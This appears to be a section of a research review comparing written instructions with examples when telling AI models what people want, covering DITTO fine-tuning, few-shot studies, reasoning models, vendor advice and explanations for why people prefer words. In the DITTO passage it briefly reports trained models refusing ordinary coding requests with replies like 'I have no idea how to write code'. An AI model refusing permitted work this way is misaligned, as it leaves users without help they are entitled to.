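The second and third rows compare words with examples most directly, and their results are very close. On each of two test tasks, 16 participants compared each method's email with the other four, giving 4 × 2 × 16 = 128 comparisons per method. Sample emails won 66 of these and written prompts won 60. The six-win difference could easily be luck, since a win rate based on 128 comparisons is uncertain by almost nine percentage points either way. With GPT-4 as the model in both cases, participants did nearly as well with words as with examples, although Shaikh and colleagues conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. Nobody tested a prompt that combined the two.

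DITTO, the researchers' own training method, did significantly better than everything else. It won 28 more comparisons than the written prompts, even though it used Mistral 7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4. But this result compares training with prompting as well as examples with words. The researchers did not train a model on participants' written instructions, and a person typing into a chat window can't retrain the model. The models are also old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

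### How DITTO learns from four emails

Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model more likely to write the sample emails, but four emails give it very little to learn from. DITTO gets more out of them by treating the model's own attempts as examples of what the person does not want. It works like this:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the sample emails.
2. Have the model write several emails of its own for each of the same tasks.
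3. Pair each of these with the person's email for that task, and assume that the person's is better.
4. Train the model to favour the better email in each pair.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the updated model.

With ten attempts per sample, four emails yield 40 pairs in every round. DITTO also reuses attempts from earlier rounds. In each training batch, 70% of the pairs compare the person's email with one from the current model, and 20% compare it with one from an earlier version. The other 10% compare a later version's email with an earlier version's, on the assumption that the model has been improving.

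For a task *x*, let *y*⁺ be the better email and *y*⁻ the worse one. Step 4 adjusts the model π to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here π_ref is a fixed earlier copy of the model, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α controls how far the model may move from the copy. The quantity falls when the model becomes more likely than the copy to write the person's email, and when it becomes less likely to write the rejected one. DITTO works better when the model keeps writing new attempts during training. In a separate test, it won 70.1% of comparisons, but only 57.3% when the model wrote all its attempts at the start.

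DITTO may do better because it changes stylistic patterns that prompting leaves in place. GPT-4's emails more often contained stock phrases such as "hope this message finds you well", and they mentioned "trust" and "initiative" even when written to close collaborators. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's training fixed this style too firmly for a few examples in a prompt to change.

Examples in a prompt still helped a good deal with style. In another experiment, GPT-4 judged which of two imitations sounded more like a given author, using texts by 20 authors. Adding seven samples to GPT-4's prompt raised its win rate from 32% to 64% for emails and blog posts, and from 19% to 54% for news articles. Telling a model to avoid sounding like an AI helped little. But nobody wrote a description of each author's style, so the experiment compared giving examples to giving almost no guidance.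 A careful description might have closed some of the gap.

One of the researchers also wrote four emails, then chose the better email in each of 500 pairs. Training on the four emails with DITTO worked better than training on the 500 choices. The model had written both emails in every pair, and neither was much like what the researcher wanted, so the choices gave the model little to learn from. The test involved only one person, but the result fits the experience of the filter-study participant who could not find enough calls for violence to label.

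Training had its own drawbacks. DITTO took about 15 minutes, compared with two for ordinary fine-tuning. The trained models also often refused to program, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." Shaikh and colleagues fixed the refusals by turning off the email training for other tasks.

### Rules that people follow but do not state

People in the email study judged the results by taste. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025) could check which rules each kind of specification captured. They showed 35 people eight pictures of red, green and blue objects in a box, all arranged according to the same 12 rules, without telling them the rules. Participants made eight arrangements that followed any patterns they had noticed, then described the patterns in plain language. Finally, they learned a formal language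 for spatial rules and used it to write a specification.

An algorithm inferred rules from each person's arrangements. It first listed the rules that all eight arrangements satisfied, then discarded any that might have held by luck. Suppose a share *q* of randomly placed objects would satisfy a rule, and the rule applies to *n* objects across the eight arrangements. Treating the objects as independent, the algorithm kept the rule only if

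$$q^n < 0.05$$

With three red objects in each arrangement, *n* is 24. If half of randomly placed objects would satisfy a rule, the chance that all 24 satisfy it by luck is about one in 17 million, so the algorithm keeps the rule. If 90% would satisfy it, the chance is 8%, and the algorithm drops the rule even if the person meant it.

The table shows how often each kind of specification included the original rules, averaged over the three rules of each type:

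| Rule | Inferred from arrangements | Plain description | Formal specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour lies in a certain direction from another | 100% | 94% | 83% |
| Every object touches another of its colour | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| Every object fits into a corner formed by walls or other objects | 90% | 63% | 7% |
| Objects stay inside the box | 80% | 3% | 2% |

A computer then produced two new arrangements for each person, one from the inferred rules and one from the person's formal specification. On a five-point scale, participants agreed that the first matched the patterns in their own arrangements and disagreed that the second did. Both results were highly significant.

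The formal specifications did worst, unsurprisingly, since participants had only just learned the language. Plain descriptions did much better, and for directions they were almost as complete as the arrangements. Cuellar and colleagues did not generate an arrangement from anyone's plain description, so we don't know whether participants would have liked the result. They also note that matching everyday sentences to formal rules takes some judgement. For instance, some participants wrote that objects were "clustering" in a corner, which could mean that the objects touched the walls or were just nearby.

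The design also favoured arrangements, because participants were reproducing patterns from pictures, and someone can copy a picture without working out all its rules. A person who packs boxes according to her own idea might leave some of it out of her arrangements as well.

In the last row of the table, about one person in 35 wrote that the objects should be inside the box, although nearly everyone put them there. Presumably the others thought it was too obvious to mention. A current language model would probably put the objects in the box without being told. The corner rule is a better case for examples, since over a third of the descriptions omitted it and a model would not guess it from common sense.

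### What examples add to a good instruction

For some time, whether examples are worth adding to a written instruction has depended on the task.

In the GPT-4 era, Srivastava, Golechha and colleagues (2024), in *NICE*, measured how much the choice of examples mattered. For each new question, they sorted the available examples into groups by their similarity to it. If *S*ⱼ is the model's score with examples from group *j*, their measure is

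$$\text{NICE} = \frac{\text{average of } S_j}{\text{largest } S_j}$$

On this measure, a value of 1 means that any examples work equally well. When sorting questions into six types, GPT-4 scored 0.52 without an instruction and 0.98 with a detailed one, so the instruction made the choice of examples almost irrelevant. When translating requests into a nested formal code, its score rose only from 0.29 to 0.38. An unfamiliar notation is harder to explain in a few sentences than the meanings of six categories.

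With a detailed instruction, GPT-4 did as well on most tasks with wrongly labeled examples as with correctly labeled ones. But the prompts always contained some examples, which may still have helped by showing what the inputs and labels looked like.

Adding examples to a prompt can also make it less effective. *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* (Sahler and Jentzsch, 2025) tested prompts that told the now outdated gpt-3.5-turbo to answer questions in the tone of a chosen emotion, such as joy or disgust. The study used a classifier to check whether the emotion came through. The best prompt without examples scored 0.739. Adding six examples by one writer raised the score to 0.785, but six by another writer, who had answered a different question, lowered it to 0.645. With examples written by a language model, the score was 0.605.

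A more recent experiment found similarly mixed results. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five models sort 200 news articles into world, sports, business and science or technology. Every prompt included an instruction that named the categories, followed by up to eight labelled articles. The scores are F1, averaged over the four categories:

| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
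|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Examples clearly helped only Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the three Llama models. Dwivedi and Soni think it could already tell the categories apart but needed examples of what an answer should look like. The gains for Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini were too small to distinguish from chance with 200 articles. The other two models did best with no examples.

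Dwivedi and Soni suggest that a few examples led Llama 3.3 70B to deliberate when it would have done better to answer immediately. Part of the drop in its score may have a simpler cause. One, two or three examples cannot cover four categories, so at least one category always had no example, and the model may have chosen it too rarely. Its score partly recovered with five examples, which fits this explanation, but stayed well below its score with no examples.

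The scoring could also have misled the researchers. Llama 3.3 70B often replied in full sentences when it had examples, and their first program for extracting labels missed many of those in the sentences. With five examples, the program scored the model at 0.26 instead of 0.79. Examples can therefore seem more harmful than they are if they change how a model phrases its answers.

The study used one task and small or older models, so it cannot establish how much examples help today's best models. It does show that "add a few examples" was poor general advice even for models still available in 2026.

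### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A worked example may add little, because these models can already find a method themselves.

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested this on two sets of maths problems with strong models, including Qwen2.5-72B. Worked solutions written by more capable models generally did better than the standard set of eight, but seldom better than no examples. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in altered versions of the real world, examples lowered accuracy for nearly every model. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 got everything right without examples and 88% to 98% right with them, depending on the rules of the altered world. Gemma 2 27B, which is not a reasoning model, was affected more than the reasoning models were, falling to 7% on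 one set of rules.

By contrast, *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found that most of the DeepSeek-R1 models it tested on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam, did best or nearly best with exactly one worked example. Adding a second or third often lowered their scores. The 2024 exam has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a score by more than three percentage points, which makes small differences between one example and none unreliable.

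All three papers found that several worked examples are rarely better than one or none for this kind of problem. But they tested models that newer ones have since surpassed, and they only asked for correct answers to problems with a known solution. A reasoning model that needs no help with algebra may still lack information about how a particular manager likes to begin an email.

### What AI companies advise

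For the newest models, the best available evidence is the advice their makers give developers. It rests partly on internal tests that outsiders can't check, but the companies have good reason to want their customers' prompts to work.

Anthropic has become less enthusiastic about examples. Its older guide, *Multishot prompting*, called for three to five examples and included the line "More examples = better performance". *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, more specifically recommends examples as a reliable way to control format, tone and structure. It also notes that worked examples influence how Claude reasons, but recommends a general request to think thoroughly over a handwritten step-by-step plan.

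OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* similarly suggests using a handful of varied examples to steer a model towards a new task. It compares a reasoning model to a senior colleague who needs only a goal, and other models to a junior one who needs explicit instructions. Nearly all the sample prompts in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* are instructions. For visual work, however, OpenAI recommends supplying a reference image, because it can add details "that are hard to describe in words".

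OpenAI recommends showing GPT-6 Astra concrete examples of how to call its coding tools, but Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that such examples restrict the company's newest models to a narrow range of approaches, and recommends designing clearer tools instead. Anthropic also deleted over 80% of the standing prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, for these models and saw no measurable loss on its coding tests. Much of the deleted text was rules, so better models can need fewer written instructions as well as fewer examples.

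Yet Anthropic still recommends showing Claude what a finished product should look like. It has found that a working mockup of a web page generally produces better results than a description or a screenshot, and it suggests using existing code or a set of tests as a specification. These are much richer than the labelled cases in a few-shot prompt. (Demonstrating the steps of a long task to an agent raises further problems.)

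On a help page, OpenAI recommends trying a request without examples first, then adding a few, and fine-tuning only if neither works. The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says* reports that the company also told users of its o-series reasoning models to begin without examples and add them as needed. A person who types an instruction first is therefore following OpenAI's advice, and departs from it only if the results disappoint her and she still does not try an example.

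### What to show and what to describe

Suppose the support manager now wants an AI to draft replies to her customers. Some of what she wants is easier to show with examples, and some is easier to describe.

Examples are a good way to convey her company's tone. "Friendly but professional" would fit thousands of companies, while three past replies show how long the messages are, whether they use first names and how much they apologise. The experiment with 20 authors supports this approach, although the study of emotional tone suggests that a poor set of samples can be worse than none. Examples can also help with format, especially when it is unusual or the model is small. For a common format, a description of each field may be enough, as it was for GPT-4o when Mao and colleagues asked it for structured data.

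She may also make some judgements reliably without ever having put them into words, such as when a complaint deserves a phone call. Her past decisions can convey these judgements, as the box arrangements conveyed the corner rule, but she will need enough decisions to include the difficult cases.

A firm restriction is better stated in words. If she wants the AI never to promise a refund before someone has checked the payment, a hundred replies without such a promise won't establish that rule, because they could also mean that none of those customers was due a refund. Examples can't establish a maximum length either, since replies of 80, 95 and 110 words are compatible with a limit of 120 or no limit at all.

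Facts are also better stated in words. A sample reply that gives a customer 30 days to return a product doesn't show whether everyone gets 30 days or only that customer. It can also go out of date without anyone noticing, because people are more likely to update a policy than a sample reply in a prompt.

For a task that takes several steps of reasoning, the manager should probably state the goal and how she will judge the answer, then see how the model does. If it uses a method she cannot accept, one worked example may help. The evidence from reasoning models gives her little reason to begin with five examples.

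### When a model copies an accident

A model that continues the patterns in its prompt cannot directly distinguish the ones the user meant from the others. Anthropic advises developers to vary their examples so that Claude does not pick up "unintended patterns", but gives no figures for how often this happens.

The manager's original four emails contain such a pattern. The two urgent ones, about logging in and being charged twice, are statements, while the other two, about the logo and dark mode, are questions. The rule "Mark statements urgent and questions not urgent" therefore fits every example, but a system that followed it would mark "Why can't any of us log in?" as not urgent.

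Accidents like this are hard to avoid in a small set. Take any irrelevant feature that an email either has or lacks, such as a greeting or a number, and suppose that each is equally likely. The chance that the feature matches the labels perfectly across *n* examples, in one direction or the other, is

$$\frac{2}{2^n}$$

For four examples, that is 1/8. If emails differ in 20 such features, independent of one another, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is

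$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{20} \approx 0.93$$

With eight examples, it falls to about 0.15. A capable model will usually ignore a coincidence that makes no sense as a reason for urgency.

The danger is greater when the AI writes text, because almost any feature of a sample could be part of the style. If the manager's three sample replies all come from the week of a serious outage, they may all include an apology and the offer of a free month. A model could reasonably treat both as company habits and offer a free month to someone who only asked about logos. The same kind of copying helped Llama 3.1 8B, which began to answer in the right form when given one labelled article.

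A statistical test cannot fully separate what people intend from what they happen to do. Cuellar and colleagues' algorithm discards patterns that could easily arise by luck, but it would keep patterns that come from habit. If a participant always put the first red object by the left wall because that spot was closest, the algorithm could infer a rule she never intended.

The manager can remove the pattern in her emails by adding two that break it: "Why can't any of us log in?", marked urgent, and "I'd love a dark mode", marked not urgent. She has to notice the pattern first, which is difficult because she already knows what the labels mean. Her written instruction partly protects against the patterns she misses, because it covers a customer who asks why nobody can log in, however he punctuates the email.

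## Why people favour words

A support manager may write an instruction because she has worked out that good examples would take too long to make, or because she underestimates how much they would help. Her prompt looks the same either way, so we can't use counts of prompts to find out why people write instructions.

Suppose she is thinking of adding one example to her instruction. The example will improve a share *r* of the next *N* emails, each improvement will save her *b* minutes, and the example will take *e* minutes to make. She gains if

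$$rNb > e$$

Suppose she has 1,000 emails, each improved email saves her half a minute, and the true *r* is 5%. The example then saves her 25 minutes, so she is right to skip it if it takes 40 minutes to make, but should make it if it takes 10. Even at 10 minutes, she won't make it if she thinks it will affect only near-copies of itself, say 0.5% of emails, because then she expects to save only two and a half minutes. She also won't if she thinks her instruction is so clear that an example would improve little.

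Some explanations for why people favour words involve no mistake. Examples can take a lot of effort to produce, people may already have put what they want into words, a written rule has uses that an example lacks, and the interface may encourage written instructions. Other explanations involve false beliefs about how widely an example applies, how the system interprets language, or how clear the instruction was. Several of these explanations can apply to the same person.

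### Making an example can mean doing the task

To show an AI an example of the wedding speech they want, a person would have to write one themselves. An instruction takes far less effort. *Vibe coding* means building software by telling an AI what one wants. In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding* (2026), people's instructions averaged about 18 words, while those written by AI models averaged 755. A person typing 40 words a minute can write 18 words in less than half a minute. Making an example that teaches well takes more effort than doing the task once, as the detours in the coloured-tile experiment by Ho and colleagues showed.

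The best evidence that effort explains the preference for words comes from cases where examples are easy to give. Novices on Excel forums, who needed to type only a result or two, mostly gave examples. The comment-filter participants liked labelling, which took only clicks, about as much as writing prompts.

The behaviour of the BotDesigner participants is harder to explain this way. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues had them copy sample dialogue into a prompt, which takes little work. This helped, but the participants still did not do it again. They might have had to write new dialogue for the next problem, however, so the second example could have taken more work than the first.

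If people favour words because examples take longer to make, they should use more examples as examples get quicker to make, with everything else unchanged. Offering examples that take no time is only a weak test of this, because even a manager who expects an example to save just two and a half minutes will accept one. It would be more informative to gradually increase the time an example takes and see when people stop making them. A manager who knows that the example will save 25 minutes should keep making it until it takes that long, while one who doubts that it will affect other emails should stop much sooner.

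### Many wishes already exist as words

A company with a refund policy has already done the hard work of describing what it wants. A manager can paste the policy into a prompt, but to convey it through examples, she would need to find or invent replies that cover all its conditions.

Sumers and colleagues use chess to illustrate the difference between words and examples. A teacher could say, "Rooks move along rows and columns." If the teacher instead dragged a rook along a row and then a column, the learner would still have to work out whether the opponent's rook moves in the same way. Castling is even harder to demonstrate, because one of its conditions is that neither the king nor the rook has moved before. A teacher could hardly convey that without showing a game in which one of them had.

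People also get a lot of practice at teaching in words. Sumers and colleagues cite earlier research finding that younger children tend to teach by demonstrating, while older children and adults tend to use language. Adults may use words in their first prompt out of habit.

A good description can make examples unnecessary. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) found that demonstrations helped an AI agent when requests were vague, but not when the description of its task was already precise.

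But people often want something without being able to describe it precisely. Many of the participants who arranged objects in a box followed rules they left out of their written descriptions, and Cuellar and colleagues conclude that natural language is an imprecise way to capture what people intend. Ellis and Huang (2026) found in *Should I State or Should I Show?* that people conveyed their preferences to an AI better by making choices than by writing prompts. As few as two choices predicted a person's preferences as well as their prompt did. Ellis and Huang think this is largely because preferences are hard to turn into prompts.

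The gap was widest among people whose choices resembled the Allais paradox, an inconsistency in how people treat risk. Such a person might pay a lot to turn a 99% chance of a prize into a certainty, but very little to turn a 10% chance into 11%. She has a real preference for certainty, but if she describes herself as "fairly cautious", an AI will have no basis for treating the last percentage point differently from the others.

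This explanation predicts that the same person will use words for wishes that she or someone else has already stated, and examples for things she can recognise but not describe. The comment-filter participants divided in roughly this way, but they gave their reasons after using the tools. A proper test would give people wishes of both kinds and record which form they used for each.

### Rules that other people can read

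Both people and the AI can use a written rule. The manager can put it in the staff handbook, show it to a lawyer or send it to an angry customer. The rule is also easier to update than a dozen sample replies.

Some people care about being able to see what rules a system follows, such as the comment-filter participant who liked the transparency of keyword rules and the administrators who couldn't read what Sheepdog had learned. When developers changed stored prompts, most of their changes were to instructions and constraints, perhaps because these are the easiest parts to revise.

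However, a person can read a rule without knowing how the AI will apply it. GPT-4 removed "Jessica is the best" while following a description whose writer presumably thought it was clear. Examples are readable too, and a new member of staff might learn more from four sorted emails than from a paragraph about urgency. The explanation also applies better to prompts stored in software than to private chats, because few people need to justify or hand over the prompt they used to get a birthday poem.

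A researcher could test this by giving everyone the same task and telling half of them that a colleague will take over their prompt next week. If the explanation is right, that half should write more rules. None of the prompting studies described earlier did this, and the stored prompts can't provide the comparison because almost all of them were meant to be reused.

### The blank box and the template

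A chat window usually has an empty text box, like a messaging app, and people know how to write a message. They can paste examples into the box, but the screen shows no hint that this might help. A form with one space for an input and another for the right output would make examples the obvious choice.

A template has a stronger effect because it shows people what a finished prompt looks like. The BotDesigner participants started from an instruction-only template and used fewer examples than the filter-builders, whose screen had a space for examples. This difference fits the explanation, but the filter-builders also had a different task and a better model.

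Small changes to a screen can affect how people specify a task. In a study by PUMICE's developers, people were less likely to use a vague concept if they could see a relevant phone screen. But they were still writing instructions, so the result does not show that a screen can make people switch to examples.

The blank chat box doesn't prevent people from using examples, since many of the Claude.ai users in Anthropic's sample typed examples into one. An instruction-only template also better explains why a person relies on words in her first prompt than why she still does in her tenth.

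A researcher could test the effect of templates by randomly giving people an instruction-only template, an examples-only template or a blank box. If defaults matter, people should mostly continue in the form they were given. If 10% of people add examples to the instruction-only template and 50% add them to the examples-only template, about 20 people per template would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Detecting a rise from 10% to 25% would take about 100 people per template.

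### Doubting that an example reaches other cases

The manager may think that an example about a double charge teaches the AI only about double charges. An instruction would then seem far more useful, because it mentions every customer who has lost money. If so, she has underestimated *r* in the calculation above.

The BotDesigner participants may have thought this way. If they believed the sample dialogue had fixed only one moment in the conversation, they had no reason to try the method on a different problem. But they may also have stopped because the bot seemed good enough.

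People can underrate examples even when the learner is human. Deans for Impact, an American organisation concerned with teacher training, asked more than 1,000 trainee teachers which of two classroom tasks would better build understanding of a concept. Only 22% chose the better task, which included both examples and non-examples (cases that show what the concept is not). The trainees may have chosen for reasons such as how long each task would take or how familiar it looked, so the survey doesn't show that they doubted whether the examples would generalise.

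People's expectations about AI can also be wrong. Ellis and Huang report that participants misjudged the relative performance of prompts and choices, and often picked the less accurate method. This is some of the most direct evidence that mistaken beliefs affect the decision. It doesn't necessarily show a bias towards words, since a participant whose prompt was more accurate could make the same mistake by picking choices. It also doesn't show that participants preferred a method despite its worse results, unless they knew the results when they picked.

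Other people seem to expect too much from examples. Participants in Hocquette and colleagues' study taught list operations with a few short, tidy lists, as though the computer would understand the general idea. One participant in the comment-filter study feared that a classifier would generalise too freely and remove comments because they mentioned Texas. Both cases are evidence against the idea that people commonly believe an example affects only similar cases. But these participants knew they were teaching a system that learned from examples, and chatbot users may think differently.

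If doubt is the cause, people should use more examples after seeing how one example affects cases they did not supply. The manager could add the email about the double charge and then see how the AI sorts 20 unfamiliar emails with and without it. If she already knew the benefit but found examples too much work, seeing this comparison should not lead her to use more of them. The BotDesigner participants saw their bot improve, but they did not get a comparison like this. Asking people beforehand how many of the 20 emails they expect the example to affect would measure the belief directly.

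### Talking to the system as to a person

People learn to ask for things by asking other people. A colleague told to find the urgent emails can ask what "urgent" means, and handing her the finished answers would be odd. Doing so with a chatbot felt like "cheating" to two of the BotDesigner participants. Someone who brings these expectations to a chatbot may make a polite request without giving examples.

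In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that people automatically treat computers as social beings, even when they know computers are not. This theory is called Computers Are Social Actors. Its proponents reasoned that for most of human history only living creatures behaved socially, so the brain has no separate way of responding to machines that behave socially.

In the original experiment, published in 1994, a computer taught each participant some facts about American culture, gave a test, and then praised its own teaching. Participants rated its performance either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. Ratings averaged 5.6 when given on the same computer and 4.5 when given on the other, as if participants were reluctant to criticise the computer directly.

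Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original experiment with 132 people instead of 20, and the average was 5.7 on both computers. The original result implies a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations, while the new one rules out a difference of more than about 0.4 in either direction. A 2020 study with robots did not find the effect either. Nass, Moon and Carney had returned to the same question earlier, in *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999).

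Heyselaar suggests that people may respond socially only to technology that is still new to them, which could include chatbots for now. She also points out that her participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite to both. Even if people are polite to chatbots, it does not follow that they will avoid examples, since a polite request can include them.

People can be friendly in words in a way they can't through demonstrations. In the collecting game, Sumers and colleagues found that teachers who shared the learner's view typed "good job" more often than any other two-word phrase. They typed it 44 times, compared with 27 for "yellow circle", the most valuable object for half the players. These teachers were writing to people, but someone who treats a chatbot the same way might like words partly because they make the exchange more pleasant.

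Being polite to an AI can improve its answers. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) compared five levels of politeness in 22,500 exchanges with five models. In English, polite exchanges produced answers that were up to 11% higher in quality. Assertive prompts did better in Spanish, and deferential ones did better in Hindi.

A bigger problem for this explanation is that people often give examples to other people, as the novices on Excel forums did. So if people treat a chatbot as a person, they should give it examples for some tasks and words for others. People also adjust to their listener, as the teachers in Kaochar and colleagues' study did when the robot could not reply.

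A researcher could test the idea by making the same AI seem more or less like a person, for instance by removing its name and chatty replies and describing it as a program that continues patterns. If people give few examples because they treat the AI with human manners, they should give more to the plainer version. Heyselaar's suggestion also implies that people should start using more examples as chatbots become familiar. The Copilot users whom Hicke and Tomlinson followed changed very little over time, but nobody counted how many examples they gave.

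### Overrating how clearly one has spoken

People who know what they mean tend to think that others will know it too. The essay *Illusion of Transparency* describes an experiment in which participants read about Mark, who ate at a restaurant that June had recommended and left her a message calling the dinner "marvelous, just marvelous". Of the participants who knew the dinner had been bad, 59% thought June would realise Mark was being sarcastic, compared with 3% of those who knew it had been good. June got the same message in both versions and knew nothing about the dinner.

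In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly measured the effect in conversation. In each of 40 pairs, one person read out ambiguous sentences, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", trying to convey a particular meaning, and the other guessed the meaning. Speakers thought they had been understood 72% of the time, but listeners understood them only 61% of the time. Speakers believed they had been understood in 46% of the cases where the listener had misunderstood, and doubted it in only 12% of the cases where the listener had understood.

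Two news reports from the University of Chicago, where Keysar and Henly worked, give the 46% a different meaning. According to the student newspaper Chicago Maroon and Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, speakers who thought they had been understood were wrong 46% of the time. The other figures show that this can't be right. If speakers correctly believed they had succeeded in 88% of the successful cases, and wrongly believed it in 46% of the failures, the share of cases in which they believed it is

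$$0.61 \times 0.88 + 0.39 \times 0.46 \approx 0.72$$

which matches the reported 72%. The share of those beliefs that were wrong is therefore

$$\frac{0.39 \times 0.46}{0.72} \approx 0.25$$

When speakers thought they had been understood, they were wrong about a quarter of the time, even though they knew that every sentence was ambiguous.

Another 37 people listened to recordings of the speakers, knowing what each speaker meant. They expected listeners to understand 56% of the time, slightly below the actual rate. Knowing the intended meaning was evidently not enough to make people overconfident. Keysar and Henly suggest that speaking takes mental effort, which leaves less for judging the result, and that speakers are too aware of the pauses and stresses they use.

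It is unclear how far this applies to typed prompts. Speakers overestimated themselves less when the ambiguity lay in a single word, such as "letter", probably because they realised that tone of voice could not help. Someone typing cannot rely on tone of voice either. But other research found that people who write sarcastic emails still "hear" the sarcasm and expect the reader to notice it.

*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022) found an even larger gap among 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers. The pairs sat back to back, and the speaker tried to convey one of four meanings of a phrase such as "What have you been up to?" Listeners chose the right meaning 44% of the time. Speakers had expected 70%, and the listeners thought they had managed 85%. The speakers also expected Americans who knew no Chinese to understand recordings of the same phrases half the time, but the Americans got 35%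 right.

This kind of overconfidence would make words seem a better choice than they are, though perhaps not by much. In the 20-minute case from the 16-rule problem, suppose the instruction succeeds 61% of the time and three examples always succeed. The examples are then worth up to 7.8 minutes of extra work. A speaker who thinks the instruction has a 72% chance of success will think they are worth only 5.6 minutes. She will choose wrongly only if the extra work takes between 5.6 and 7.8 minutes. With the Mandarin speakers' numbers, the range is wider, from 6 to 11.2 minutes.

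Unlike these speakers, people who use an AI can usually see what it did with their words. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* warns that its results apply more directly to one-way messages than to conversations, where people can notice and correct misunderstandings. Overconfidence may explain why a first prompt is short and has no examples, but it is a less convincing explanation for why people keep using words alone after several bad answers. Even the short first prompt could be sensible if the user expects to correct the result.

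The recordings suggest a test in which the manager writes an instruction and predicts how many of 20 emails the AI will sort correctly. A colleague who knows what the manager wants, but did not write the instruction, makes the same prediction. If the manager is overrating her own clarity, her prediction should be too high and her colleague's should be closer. She should also be more willing to add examples after seeing the mistakes. Keysar and Henly's work supports the part about overrating clarity for people talking to people, but the part about examples is untested.

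### Giving words and following examples

People may prefer to give instructions but rely on examples when learning. In six experiments, LeFevre and Dixon (1986) gave people written instructions for solving reasoning problems, along with an example that conflicted with them. A worksheet might, for instance, ask for the next item in a series but give a sample answer that picks the odd one out. Most participants consistently followed the example and ignored the instructions. Other research of the period found that students tended to solve exercises by looking for a similar worked problem.

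If people follow examples but give words, they aren't supplying what they themselves find most useful. However, the evidence for this mismatch comes from different people doing different tasks, and LeFevre and Dixon didn't test whether words or examples taught people better. When the two conflict, people may follow the example because copying it is easier than reading a paragraph.

Learners do not always prefer examples, either. When teachers in the 2020 collecting game shared the learner's view, learners rated teachers who chatted 4.83 out of 6 for helpfulness and teachers who demonstrated 4.16. The two groups of learners earned almost the same scores. Sumers and colleagues found no significant overall difference in these ratings between chat and demonstration, so the results do not show that learners prefer words, nor do they show a strong preference for examples.

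Unlike LeFevre and Dixon's participants, language models tend to follow descriptions over examples when the two conflict. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) gave models two specifications that disagreed and checked which one their answers followed. Models followed ordinary descriptions over input-output examples 77.8% of the time, although the size of the preference varied from model to model. They followed descriptions in mathematical notation over examples 93% of the time and over ordinary descriptions 87% of the time. A similar preference may explain why GPT-4 ignored the example that the comment-filter participant pasted.

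An AI may be more likely to follow a user's instruction than her example, even if she would have followed the example herself. This is a reason to get the instruction right, and if users have noticed it, it may be one reason they favour instructions. But a model that follows the instruction when the two conflict can still do better with both when they agree.

To test whether the asymmetry is real, researchers would need to study the same people in both roles. Each person could specify a task for someone else, and later carry out a similar task from instructions and an example that conflict. If people give instructions but follow examples, many of those who wrote only instructions should follow the example.

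### Telling the explanations apart

The effort of giving examples is the best-supported explanation so far, because people have readily used examples in several settings where giving them took a few seconds. Ellis and Huang's results show that mistaken beliefs matter too, but there is little evidence that these beliefs consistently lead people to favour words.

The explanations are hard to separate because one change can affect several of them. A tool that offers ready-made examples makes them easier to give, but it also gives people a new default and implies that examples work. Showing people the AI's results could correct both doubt about examples and overconfidence about instructions. A researcher could distinguish these two by showing some people only the mistakes their instruction caused, and others only the improvement an example made for somebody else. Seeing the mistakes should change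 people's behaviour if they were overrating their instructions, while seeing the improvement should change it if they doubted that examples generalise.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Making an example costs too much | People use more examples as the cost falls, and stop only when the effort exceeds the real benefit | Partly. People often use cheap examples, but nobody varied the cost alone |
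| The wish already exists as words | The same person describes wishes she has stated before and gives examples of things she can only recognise | Partly. Comment-filter participants gave reasons like these afterwards |
| Written rules are easier to share and edit | People write more rules when a colleague will take over the prompt | No |
| The box or template suggests instructions | People given an examples-only template add more examples | No. BotDesigner had a single template |
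| People doubt that examples generalise | Seeing an example improve unseen cases leads people to use more examples at the same cost | No. BotDesigner participants saw their bot improve, but without a comparison on unseen cases |
| People treat the system as a human listener | Making the same AI seem less human leads people to give it more examples | No. Politeness to desktop computers failed to replicate, but that is a different question |
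| People overrate their own clarity | They overestimate their own instructions more than a colleague does, and add examples after seeing the mistakes | Only the overestimation, and only between people |
| People give words but follow examples | Those who write only instructions still follow an example that contradicts an instruction | Only in part. LeFevre and Dixon tested what people follow, but not what the same people give |

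## Interfaces that draw out examples

Creating good examples is hard, so designers have tried at least five ways to take over some of the work. A tool can treat users' edits as examples, propose borderline cases for them to judge, ask them to show what they mean, turn their examples into a rule they can correct, or give them a form with spaces for examples.

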